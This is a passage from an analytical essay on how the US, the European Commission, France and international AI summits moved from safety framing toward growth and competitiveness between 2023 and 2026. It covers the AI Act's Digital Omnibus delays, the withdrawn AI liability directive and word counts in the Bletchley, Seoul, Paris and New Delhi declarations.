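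Supporters of the change saw a more complete reversal. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, described Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based" and Vance's Paris speech as the end of a one-month correction. This roughly fits the White House's public message, which shifted from promise and peril to dominance within days. It is less fair to Biden, who made innovation the second of his eight principles and wanted to attract the world's AI specialists. It also leaves out the safety work that Trump's officials kept.

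Trump's own record complicates the explanation further. In 2019 he signed an order that promoted AI research but also told agencies to "protect civil liberties, privacy and American values". In the last weeks of his first term he signed another promoting "trustworthy" AI in government, a word that Biden later put in the title of his own order. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a lobby group for software companies, told Fortune in 2024 that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches. Trump was more willing to write about risk in 2019 and 2020 than in January 2025. AI had become far more powerful by 2025, which might have led him to say more about danger, but Biden had made AI safety a Democratic policy, and some of Trump's new supporters were investors who wanted less regulation.

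Weak growth is a poor explanation for the American change, because Washington changed its language more abruptly than London did despite a stronger economy.

Some Republicans also disagreed that winning the race meant removing rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters defended the ban as necessary to beat China. The Republican-majority Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

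## The European Commission: one president, two messages

The European Commission's message on AI changed between 2023 and 2025 under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, who has held the post since December 2019. The Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how countries apply them. In September 2023 von der Leyen read a warning about human extinction from AI to the European Parliament. In February 2025 she told the Paris summit that Europe should embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere".

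### The address of September 2023

Von der Leyen (2023) devoted about 500 words of a long speech, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, to AI. After one sentence on its benefits for health care, productivity and the climate, she warned of "very real threats" and read out the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sunak quoted six weeks later. She credited it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts".

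She then proposed a global framework for AI with three parts, in this order: guardrails, governance and innovation. Under guardrails, which she called the "number one priority", she asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under governance, she proposed an international panel of experts like the one on climate, as Sunak also did that autumn. Under innovation, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers, but she ended even that part by calling for "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI". She usually said that Europe should "guide" the technology.

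The passage frames AI mainly as a safety issue, putting safety first and giving it the most space. Elsewhere in the address, von der Leyen spoke of "strong economic headwinds" and promised to start cutting companies' reporting duties by a quarter. Just before turning to digital policy, she said she had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, to write a report on European competitiveness. She already had a growth agenda in 2023, but AI was only a small part of it.

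### The Paris speech

Seventeen months later, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) began by calling the Paris meeting the "third Summit on AI safety", a name its French hosts had dropped. Earlier summits, she said, had built a consensus that AI would be safe, and Europe now needed to "act and accelerate". She wanted Europe to use AI to become more competitive, and to "supercharge" its own open style of innovation. She used the word "race" four times and never used "risk" or "threat".

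Her main passage on safety takes up about 50 of roughly 1,000 words. She said that AI "has to be safe" and that the AI Act was meant to provide one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, which was also good for business. In the next sentence she promised to cut red tape.

Most of the president's speech is about investment. The Commission was already putting €10 billion into "AI factories", which give start-ups and scientists access to supercomputers, and now planned much larger "gigafactories" for training very large models. She also launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Investors and companies had pledged three quarters of that sum through the European AI Champions Initiative, and she added €50 billion. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*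 (2025). In the press release, which IEU Monitoring (2025) reprinted, she wanted AI to be "a force for good and for growth", although on stage she had said only "a force for good".

Her view of how fast AI was advancing hadn't changed much. In 2023 she said AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", so governments had less and less time to guide it responsibly. In Paris she noted that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and argued that Europe should hurry to build and use them. Her new message, like Clifford's move from the safety summit to the growth plan, doesn't necessarily mean that her beliefs had changed.

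The audiences also differed, since von der Leyen spoke to legislators in 2023 and partly to investors and business leaders in 2025. Her September 2025 State of the Union address is a fairer comparison because she gave it to the same parliament on the same annual occasion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, called competitiveness "an essential cornerstone" of that speech, so the new emphasis was not just for investors.

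Von der Leyen was already using opportunity framing at Davos in January 2024, four months after she had quoted the extinction warning. In *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full* (von der Leyen, 2024), she described herself as a technology optimist, said the global race was already on and tied Europe's competitiveness to the adoption of AI. She may have been choosing her words for another business audience, but the speech came before the European elections, Draghi's report, Trump's victory and DeepSeek's rise.

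### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate specific uses of AI. It would ban a few, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants or controlling borders. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament also wanted requirements for the general-purpose models on which such applications could be built.

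In November 2023, within weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for general-purpose AI models. They argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology itself to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had Mistral AI to consider and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American companies. OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter treatment of general-purpose models.

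Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the three governments lost most of the argument. The law requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The EU wrote the concerns raised at Bletchley into binding law, which neither Britain nor the United States did in any lasting way. But more than a year before Trump returned to office, the governments of its three largest economies had argued that such rules would hold back European companies.

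### A new mandate

In the European elections of June 2024, von der Leyen's centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP), remained the largest in the Parliament. Liberals and Greens lost seats, and parties further to the right gained seats. The Parliament re-elected her in July. Her new team took office in December, with Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, in charge of digital policy.

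The election may still partly explain the shift. Von der Leyen stayed, but she now depended on a more conservative parliament and had a new colleague who wanted simpler rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for member governments, listed "simplification as a support tool to EU competitiveness" under the heading of the new 2024–2029 mandate.

In *The future of European competitiveness*, published in September 2024, Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly because its productivity had grown more slowly, above all in technology, and that it needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year. He wrote that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. He also criticised the EU's many overlapping digital laws, including the AI Act. He called slow growth "an existential challenge", a term politicians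 had used for AI the year before.

The report gave von der Leyen a respected economist's case for treating AI as a question of productivity, though she had commissioned it, so it was not really outside pressure. In April 2025, the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* opened with the aim of making the EU "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". Another strategy that autumn encouraged organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions.

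### The withdrawn liability proposal

On the day of the Paris speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw its AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation in court, partly by making it easier to prove what had caused the harm. IAPP reported that the Commission was withdrawing it because there was "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the Parliament.

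That reason was at least partly true, since many member states were sceptical. But the Commission had sent them an updated draft as recently as July 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Poland, which chaired the member states' meetings in the first half of 2025, had wanted to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reported that the proposal was added to the withdrawal list at the last moment, after pressure from Virkkunen. In April she gave a parliamentary committee a broader reason, saying the EU should fully apply the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones (Euronews, 2025).

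Vance had criticised European regulation in Paris on the same day, which made the withdrawal look like a concession. A report from that day said Brussels "appeared to align with Washington" (Bortoletto, 2025). Vance's speech can hardly have caused a decision that the Commission adopted within hours of it, though officials already knew what the new administration thought of European technology rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepted that American opposition may have played a part, but noted that the proposal's prospects had been poor before the summit. The proposal also lacked support in the new Parliament, where the EPP, the liberals and the far-right Patriots rejected it in committee that February, Bird & Bird reported. The Commission formally withdrew it in October.

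### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a better test of whether the Commission meant its new language, because changing a law already in force is harder than withdrawing a stalled proposal. In EU usage, an omnibus is a single bill that amends several existing laws.

In July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, warning of damage to "the EU's competitiveness in the global AI race". The Commission resisted at first. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that it was not considering a general delay. According to IAPP, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the Parliament in September that there would be no "overall moratorium", but didn't rule out a partial one when asked.

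The Commission proposed a partial delay on 19 November 2025. Negotiators for the member states and the Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it in June (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

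The companies had asked for a two-year delay. The new law delays the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

They had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models but did not get one. Those rules had applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* said the deal would strengthen the enforcement powers of the AI Office, which supervises such models. The law also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

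The EU thus kept its rules on the most powerful models and postponed those that protect people such as job applicants and asylum seekers from bad automated decisions. Britain and the United States had made a roughly similar choice about their institutes' work, but they abandoned or never passed protections that the EU only postponed.

### The Commission's own reasons

Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office, contains the Commission's memorandum explaining its proposal. The Commission began with competitiveness and lighter burdens on business, then turned to delays in preparing for the high-risk rules. Companies can show that they comply with these rules by following agreed technical standards, but the standards were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law.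 The Commission argued that applying the rules anyway would raise costs and slow innovation.

Virkkunen had made the same argument about standards a week before the proposal, telling reporters that industry needed them a year before the rules applied (Euronews (2025)). The difficulty was real, and even a government fully committed to the safety framing might have delayed the rules. But it doesn't explain the rest of the proposal, such as fewer registration duties and lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies, which follow from the wish to cut costs.

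The Commission estimated that the AI changes would save between €297 million and €433 million, less than a tenth of the €5 billion it expected from its whole digital package. That was too little to revive an economy of about €18 trillion. The Commission still presented even this minor legal change as help for the economy, which is the important point for the growth explanation.

The Commission did not mention the United States among its reasons, but American pressure was public. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs, and Thierry Breton, who had overseen the drafting of the AI Act as a commissioner, accused Washington of being behind attempts to dismantle Europe's digital laws, according to European Newsroom. The fine suggests that the Commission wasn't simply giving way. But officials would have had good reason not to write down a concession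 to Trump, so their silence is only weak evidence that American pressure had no effect.

The role of European governments and firms is better documented. The national leaders' October 2025 conclusions called for "further ambitious simplification packages", a phrase the Commission quoted in its slides. The day before the proposal came out, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Macron called for less strict digital rules. The Czech industry minister said his ministry's long efforts had shaped the measures. European companies' access has since become more formal. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens set up a group with a direct line to von der Leyen. The same month, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) described in *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* a complaint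 against the Commission's new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens.

Critics saw the influence of the large American companies instead. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, a consumer organisation, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Euronews (2025)). In January 2026 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the wider digital package with the companies' lobbying positions article by article and found what they called Big Tech's fingerprints, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) reported. Such a match shows that the companies got things they wanted, but not that the Commission acted at their request, since European firms and governments were asking for much the same relief from the AI Act.

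The evidence is firmer that developers influenced what von der Leyen believed about the technology. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request for the source of this claim. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported that the Commission's answer pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei and Altman had also signed the extinction statement she quoted in 2023, according to its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, so she had relied on both men when warning about AI as well as when promoting it.

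More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argued that such forecasts had also entered policy, because the AI Continent plan expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". AI developers may have supplied the facts behind her forecast, right or wrong, without choosing her policy. In her 2023 speech, she took their word on AI's power and still called for guardrails.

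Von der Leyen gave her fullest account of the pressures in August 2026. The National (2026) reported that she told businesses that cheap imported energy, open global trade, growing access to the Chinese market and American protection had "all disappeared", and that AI could help make up for Europe's lost economic power. She described weak growth and geopolitics as one problem, part of which was that Europe could no longer count on the United States as an ally.

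### Simpler rules or weaker ones

The Commission has consistently denied that it is weakening protection. Virkkunen said in November 2025 that "simplification does not mean softening our safeguards". When negotiators agreed the final text in May 2026, she said the text made innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", as Finance Connect reported. In its memorandum, the Commission called the changes "technical in nature" and wrote that they would not change which AI systems the law covers or what it requires of them. For that reason, it did not carry out a full impact assessment.

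The reply is mostly fair about the delay. The high-risk requirements remain in the law, and rules that companies don't know how to follow may protect people poorly. Even so, someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original AI Act. Without the liability proposal, they will also find it harder to win compensation.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nearly agreed with the Commission that little had changed, but meant it as a criticism. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to gain time.

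The reply is weakest on machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, pointed out that the final deal removed machinery and its AI safety components from the rules that apply directly to high-risk systems. Their example is a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and never triggers the emergency brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into a separate law on machines.

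## The Paris summit of February 2025

The message of the summit series changed partly because France became the host. President Emmanuel Macron had been promoting AI as a source of growth since at least June 2023, when Sunak was warning of its dangers. Macron acted on that view at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, where he widened the programme, gave safety a smaller place and announced a large sum of investment.

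### The French design

The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists the summit's three aims as wider access to "independent, safe and reliable" AI, lower energy use by AI, and effective and inclusive global governance of AI. The organisers divided the preparations into five work tracks, each with its own envoy: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under the track on trust.

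The organisers wrote that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus on AI and that it was time for practical solutions and common standards, including "high levels of safety and security". They did not present the word "Action" as a retreat from safety, which they called central to trust. They saw trust as a condition for AI that serves the public. Donelan had argued much the same in Britain's 2023 white paper.

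The track on trust covered fewer risks than the earlier summits had. The organisers promised work on cybersecurity, false information and "serious risks that could result from malicious use". Their description of the track did not mention AI systems escaping human control, a risk governments had written about at both Bletchley and Seoul.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote that France wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". She was writing about making AI accessible to ordinary people, so the phrase may not have been aimed at those who feared catastrophe. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates in Paris heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

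France had a serious argument for a broader event, since only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none, according to the press kit. It made India co-chair and brought more than 700 people into the preparatory groups. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a week of events around the summit, which began with a scientific conference and a cultural weekend and ended with a Business Day for companies and investors, held on the same day as the leaders' session.

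### The €109 billion

Macron announced the investment on 9 February, the evening before the summit, according to the Tunisian business magazine Managers. Companies had promised to put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres. He compared the sum with Stargate, the American project for at least $500 billion of AI infrastructure that Trump had presented in January. The comparison was fair relative to population, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States and €109 billion was a little more than a fifth of Stargate's total. Both figures were promises, and the French one was private money, so it is better evidence of what Macron wanted from the summit than of what his government would spend.

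When he closed the first day, Macron told the entrepreneurs and investors in the hall that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that this was "exactly what this summit is about". Vie publique's *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) is the French government's transcript of the speech.

Macron spent much of his speech on electricity. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so he argued that it could supply new data centres without depriving anyone. Adapting Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", he said that France's was "plug, baby, plug". He had 35 sites ready and promised to apply the "Notre-Dame approach", named after the cathedral that France rebuilt in five years by setting a deadline, cutting procedures and putting one person in charge.

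Macron did not mention AI safety or catastrophic risk in that speech. He promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and left "smart regulation" for the leaders' meeting the next day. CSIS noted that he did not mention fundamental rights or trustworthiness as part of the European model, though the EU had built its approach to AI on both since 2020.

### Macron in 2023 and 2025

Macron was president throughout, so speeches by the same leader can be compared, and their audiences were unusually similar. On 14 June 2023 he spoke at VivaTech, a Paris technology trade show that draws the same kind of entrepreneurs and investors he addressed at the Grand Palais.

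At VivaTech, Macron announced €500 million to "create champions" in AI, according to AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023). Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, wrote that he wanted to "invest like crazy" while other governments were starting to think about regulation. Asked about the AI Act, which was still being negotiated, he said the worst outcome would be for Europe to invest much less than the United States and China, fail to produce leading companies and yet "decide to start with regulation", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

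Macron still supported some regulation. The same week, he called for "global regulation" of AI, according to DP Tribune's *France sees global A.I. regulation ideas by the end of this year* (2023). Outlook India's *French President Emmanuel Macron Wants To Boost AI* (2023) lists his complaint that Europe was too far behind on innovation before his complaint that it was "regulating too slowly". He wanted the rules to be "smart", a word he used again in 2025.

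In May 2024, before Trump's victory and the alarm over DeepSeek, Macron told CNBC that it was "insane" to have a world where all the giants came from China and the United States, NBC Los Angeles reported.

At the leaders' session on 11 February 2025, Macron drew three messages from the summit: innovation, trust and international governance, in that order, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*. Von der Leyen's list in 2023 had been guardrails, governance and innovation, and Macron's left out guardrails, her first priority. However, he had already used the same order at VivaTech.

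His message therefore changed very little. The sums grew, and in 2025 he spoke of simplifying rules and no longer complained that Europe made them too slowly, but he presented AI as an opportunity both times. He has since combined safety and opportunity. In November 2026 he issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and less than four weeks later he urged Europe to invest faster, as Euronews reported in *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

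Although Macron did not change his mind, his case helps in judging what influenced officials. According to Outlook India, he met Sam Altman of OpenAI in May 2023, the same month Altman met Sunak. Afterwards Sunak talked about existential threats and Macron about national champions. What Altman told each of them is not public, and he may have adjusted his pitch, but meeting a leading developer was evidently not enough to make a national leader adopt safety framing. Macron also had a French developer, Mistral AI, to consider. At VivaTech, according to a transcript in the French Tech Journal, Mistral's Arthur Mensch told him that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act risked hampering innovation and asked how it could change. Five months later France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models.

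### Vance's four points

JD Vance spoke for about a quarter of an hour on 11 February, three weeks after taking office. After saying that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety, he made four points, which Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) sets out as the administration's priorities:

1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States should be the partner other countries choose.
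2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry as it was taking off.
3. AI should be free of ideological bias, and no one should use American AI for censorship.
4. AI should develop in a way that is good for workers and creates jobs.

Vance aimed his attack on regulation at his hosts. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he named two EU laws, neither of them specific to AI. He said the Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, left small firms with "endless legal compliance costs" unless they blocked European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also accused allies of driving reliable power off their grids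 just when AI needed it, a complaint that suited Macron because France had nuclear plants.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and he promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else. He had said the same as a senator. His description of regulation as a favour to the largest developers is evidence against the view that Washington took its message from OpenAI or Google. His argument was much closer to that of the investors in smaller firms who had backed Trump.

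The most quoted line in Vance's speech was that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", which The Spectator used to introduce *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. According to The American Bazaar, Vance also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance and to spread propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. In this account, AI becomes dangerous when a hostile government obtains it, so the remedy is to guard the technology, and a country that believes this has every reason to build more of it. The Bletchley signatories had instead worried about models that their makers could not fully predict or control.

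Vance said AI "will never replace human beings" and would make them more productive, so he proposed nothing to prevent job losses. He added that too many leaders of the AI industry "miss the point" when they talk about replacing workers. He again disagreed with the developers, some of whom were more worried about jobs than he was, at least in public.

### What the signatories agreed

Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the summit's final text, which has six short sections. The signatories chose six priorities:

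- access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- international cooperation

At the summit, nine countries, among them France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work.

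The safety section of the summit statement takes up 69 of its 793 words. In it, the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false and manipulated information. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

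The speeches had little influence on this wording, at least for Europe. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), EU member states had unanimously endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so Vance's speech did not frighten them into dropping anything.

China, India, Japan, Canada and the whole of the EU signed. An early list of signatories on Digital Watch also includes non-government signatories such as the company Hugging Face and the European consumer group BEUC. Besides Britain and the United States, four countries represented at Bletchley are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but these four may instead have signed later or not been asked in time.

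### Two refusals

A British government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to answer "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly thought it contained too much. CSIS lists multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment as the themes they disliked. Some later accounts merge the two positions. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, wrote that both countries had argued the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security, but the British spokesperson did not mention innovation in the quoted remarks.

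According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had insisted on leaving existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations out of the summit's final text. The text covers the environmental impact and the United Nations but not existential risk. If the report was right, the organisers met one of the three American demands, and the United States still did not sign. This was probably a small concession, because France had already shown little interest in existential risk.

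Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which helps test their explanations for not signing in Paris. The American explanation fits this decision fairly well, since the Indian text does not mention diversity or the United Nations and treats AI's demand for energy mainly as a reason to make systems more efficient. The British explanation fits less well, because the New Delhi declaration contains even less about governance than the Paris one, and its few lines on security would hardly satisfy a government that wanted harder questions answered.

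The British may still have been sincere in 2025. Three days after the summit, Kyle told the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, which fits a complaint about missing security content. But ministers may have had a second motive, such as avoiding a public split from the new administration in Washington, and by 2026 they may have cared less about the content of summit declarations. CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* took the British prime minister's absence from Paris as another sign of discomfort with the new agenda. However, it misidentified the prime minister as Sunak, who had left office seven months earlier, so its reading of British motives deserves limited trust.

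### The missing thresholds

The ministers at Seoul had said, in a statement published by the Australian government, that they aimed to propose shared thresholds for severe risk before the French summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The French organisers had promised in their press kit only to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments.

CSIS reported that many of the developers that had signed the Seoul commitments had complied, but that none presented its safety framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks and on new security threats at hotels around Paris.

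By February 2025, several developers had written down their own thresholds, but governments had no common ones to compare them with. The EU's AI Act set a legal threshold, but negotiators had agreed on it before the Seoul summit, and it is based on the computation used to train a model rather than on what the model can do.

No government seems to have explained what became of the plan. It was easy to drop because the ministers had only stated an ambition. Since May 2024, the United States had also elected a president who regarded such limits as obstacles, and developers in China, which had not signed the Seoul statement, had nearly caught up with American ones. France did not want to make the limits the centre of its summit.

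Ministers in Seoul had also looked forward to the final version of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. That expectation was met when Bengio's team of more than a hundred contributors published it about a week before the Paris summit. Governments did almost nothing with the report in Paris, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers confined discussion of it to a back room.

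### A failure or a useful widening

Ó hÉigeartaigh said that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Many civil society groups shared his disappointment. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, and Amodei of Anthropic also criticised the summit. The critics argued that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley while the governments' response had shrunk.

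Others thought the summit had corrected a mistake. An essay on eTrade for all called it "a success that brought much-needed clarity to the global AI debate". According to CADE's summary, Jovan Kurbalija, who writes on digital diplomacy, similarly thought Paris had moved attention from distant, theoretical dangers to jobs, consumer protection and the dominance of a few large companies. Neff, the Prospect union and others had complained in 2023 that Bletchley left out these subjects. Kurbalija also thought Paris had encouraged each country to develop AI within its own legal and political traditions.

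The second verdict is hard to dispute on participation. More countries took part, a developing country shared the chair, and leaders discussed AI's energy use at one of these summits for the first time. But CSIS found few concrete actions behind the statement's aims and no substantial commitments on the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who might have been expected to criticize only the treatment of extreme risks, wrote that discussion of present-day harms was "notably muted" as well. If he is right, the summit paid less attention than earlier summits to both current and distant dangers.

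A broader agenda didn't require a thinner section on safety either. At Seoul, ministers had added innovation and inclusivity and still described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. The French could have built on that text but didn't, which looks like a choice about emphasis that was predictable from Macron's record.

The two camps are closer on what should follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want India to make safety the central topic of the next summit again. He thought that discussing extreme risk together with inclusion and growth would produce weak agreements on all of them, and that the most advanced models needed separate talks among the countries able to test them. He expected the US government to be more open to this narrower approach because it would not require rules for the whole economy.

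Writing in July, Fuelle and Lang (2025) saw Paris as an early sign of what many governments did in the following months, which was to put money into research and data centres and try to slow new regulation. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, they cited a G7 statement on "AI for Prosperity" that June as another example. They recommended keeping testing and evaluation on the agenda as a condition for adopting AI, which is close to what the British had been arguing since 2023.

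### The New Delhi declaration

India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, went further in the same direction. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes seven pillars, or "chakras", including skills, social access, scientific research and energy efficiency. Under most pillars, the endorsers "take note" of something India or its partners had prepared, such as a charter on sharing AI resources, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, or a playbook for training workers.

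The India AI Impact Summit declaration, in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 900 words, which helps explain why so many governments could endorse it. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still endorsed the declaration, as the Oman Observer reported. India had delayed its release by a day to collect more endorsements. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

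### Counting the words

The four declarations are short enough to compare by counting words. The figures below cover the main body of each text, excluding headings, notes and lists of signatories. For Seoul, they cover only the leaders' declaration, not its annex or the ministers' statement. They include compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", but don't treat "safeguards" as a form of "safe". Each cell gives the rate per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.

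| Declaration | Words | Safe, safety | Risk | Innovation, innovative | Opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 13.2 (15) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) | 2.6 (3) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 17.6 (12) | 5.9 (4) | 7.3 (5) | 2.9 (2) |
| Paris, 2025 | 793 | 7.6 (6) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) | 1.3 (1) |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 4.5 (4) | 1.1 (1) |

The Paris rate for "safe" and "safety", for instance, is 7.6 uses per 1,000 words (six uses in 793 words).

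The zero counts for the New Delhi declaration match CEPA's report that it never uses "risk" or "safety". Its headings don't contain the words either. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, nonetheless described the declaration as cautious about "AI safety risks", from misinformation to new pathogens, none of which the text mentions.

"Risk" shows the clearest trend, falling at each summit, from 18 uses to none. The other columns are harder to interpret. "Safety" appeared most often at Seoul, although that summit diluted the safety agenda, and "opportunity" became rarer as governments began to emphasize opportunity. The Paris signatories used "safe" and "safety" twice as often as "innovation", although critics called the summit a failure on safety.

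These word counts are hard to interpret, partly because the numbers are so small that one more use of "opportunity" would have doubled the Paris rate. Slogans also distort the counts. In the Seoul text, all five uses of "innovation" or "innovative" and five of the twelve uses of "safe" and "safety" come from repetitions of the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or its adjectives. Of the six uses of "safe" and "safety" in the Paris text, two are in lists of adjectives and another is in the Bletchley summit's name.

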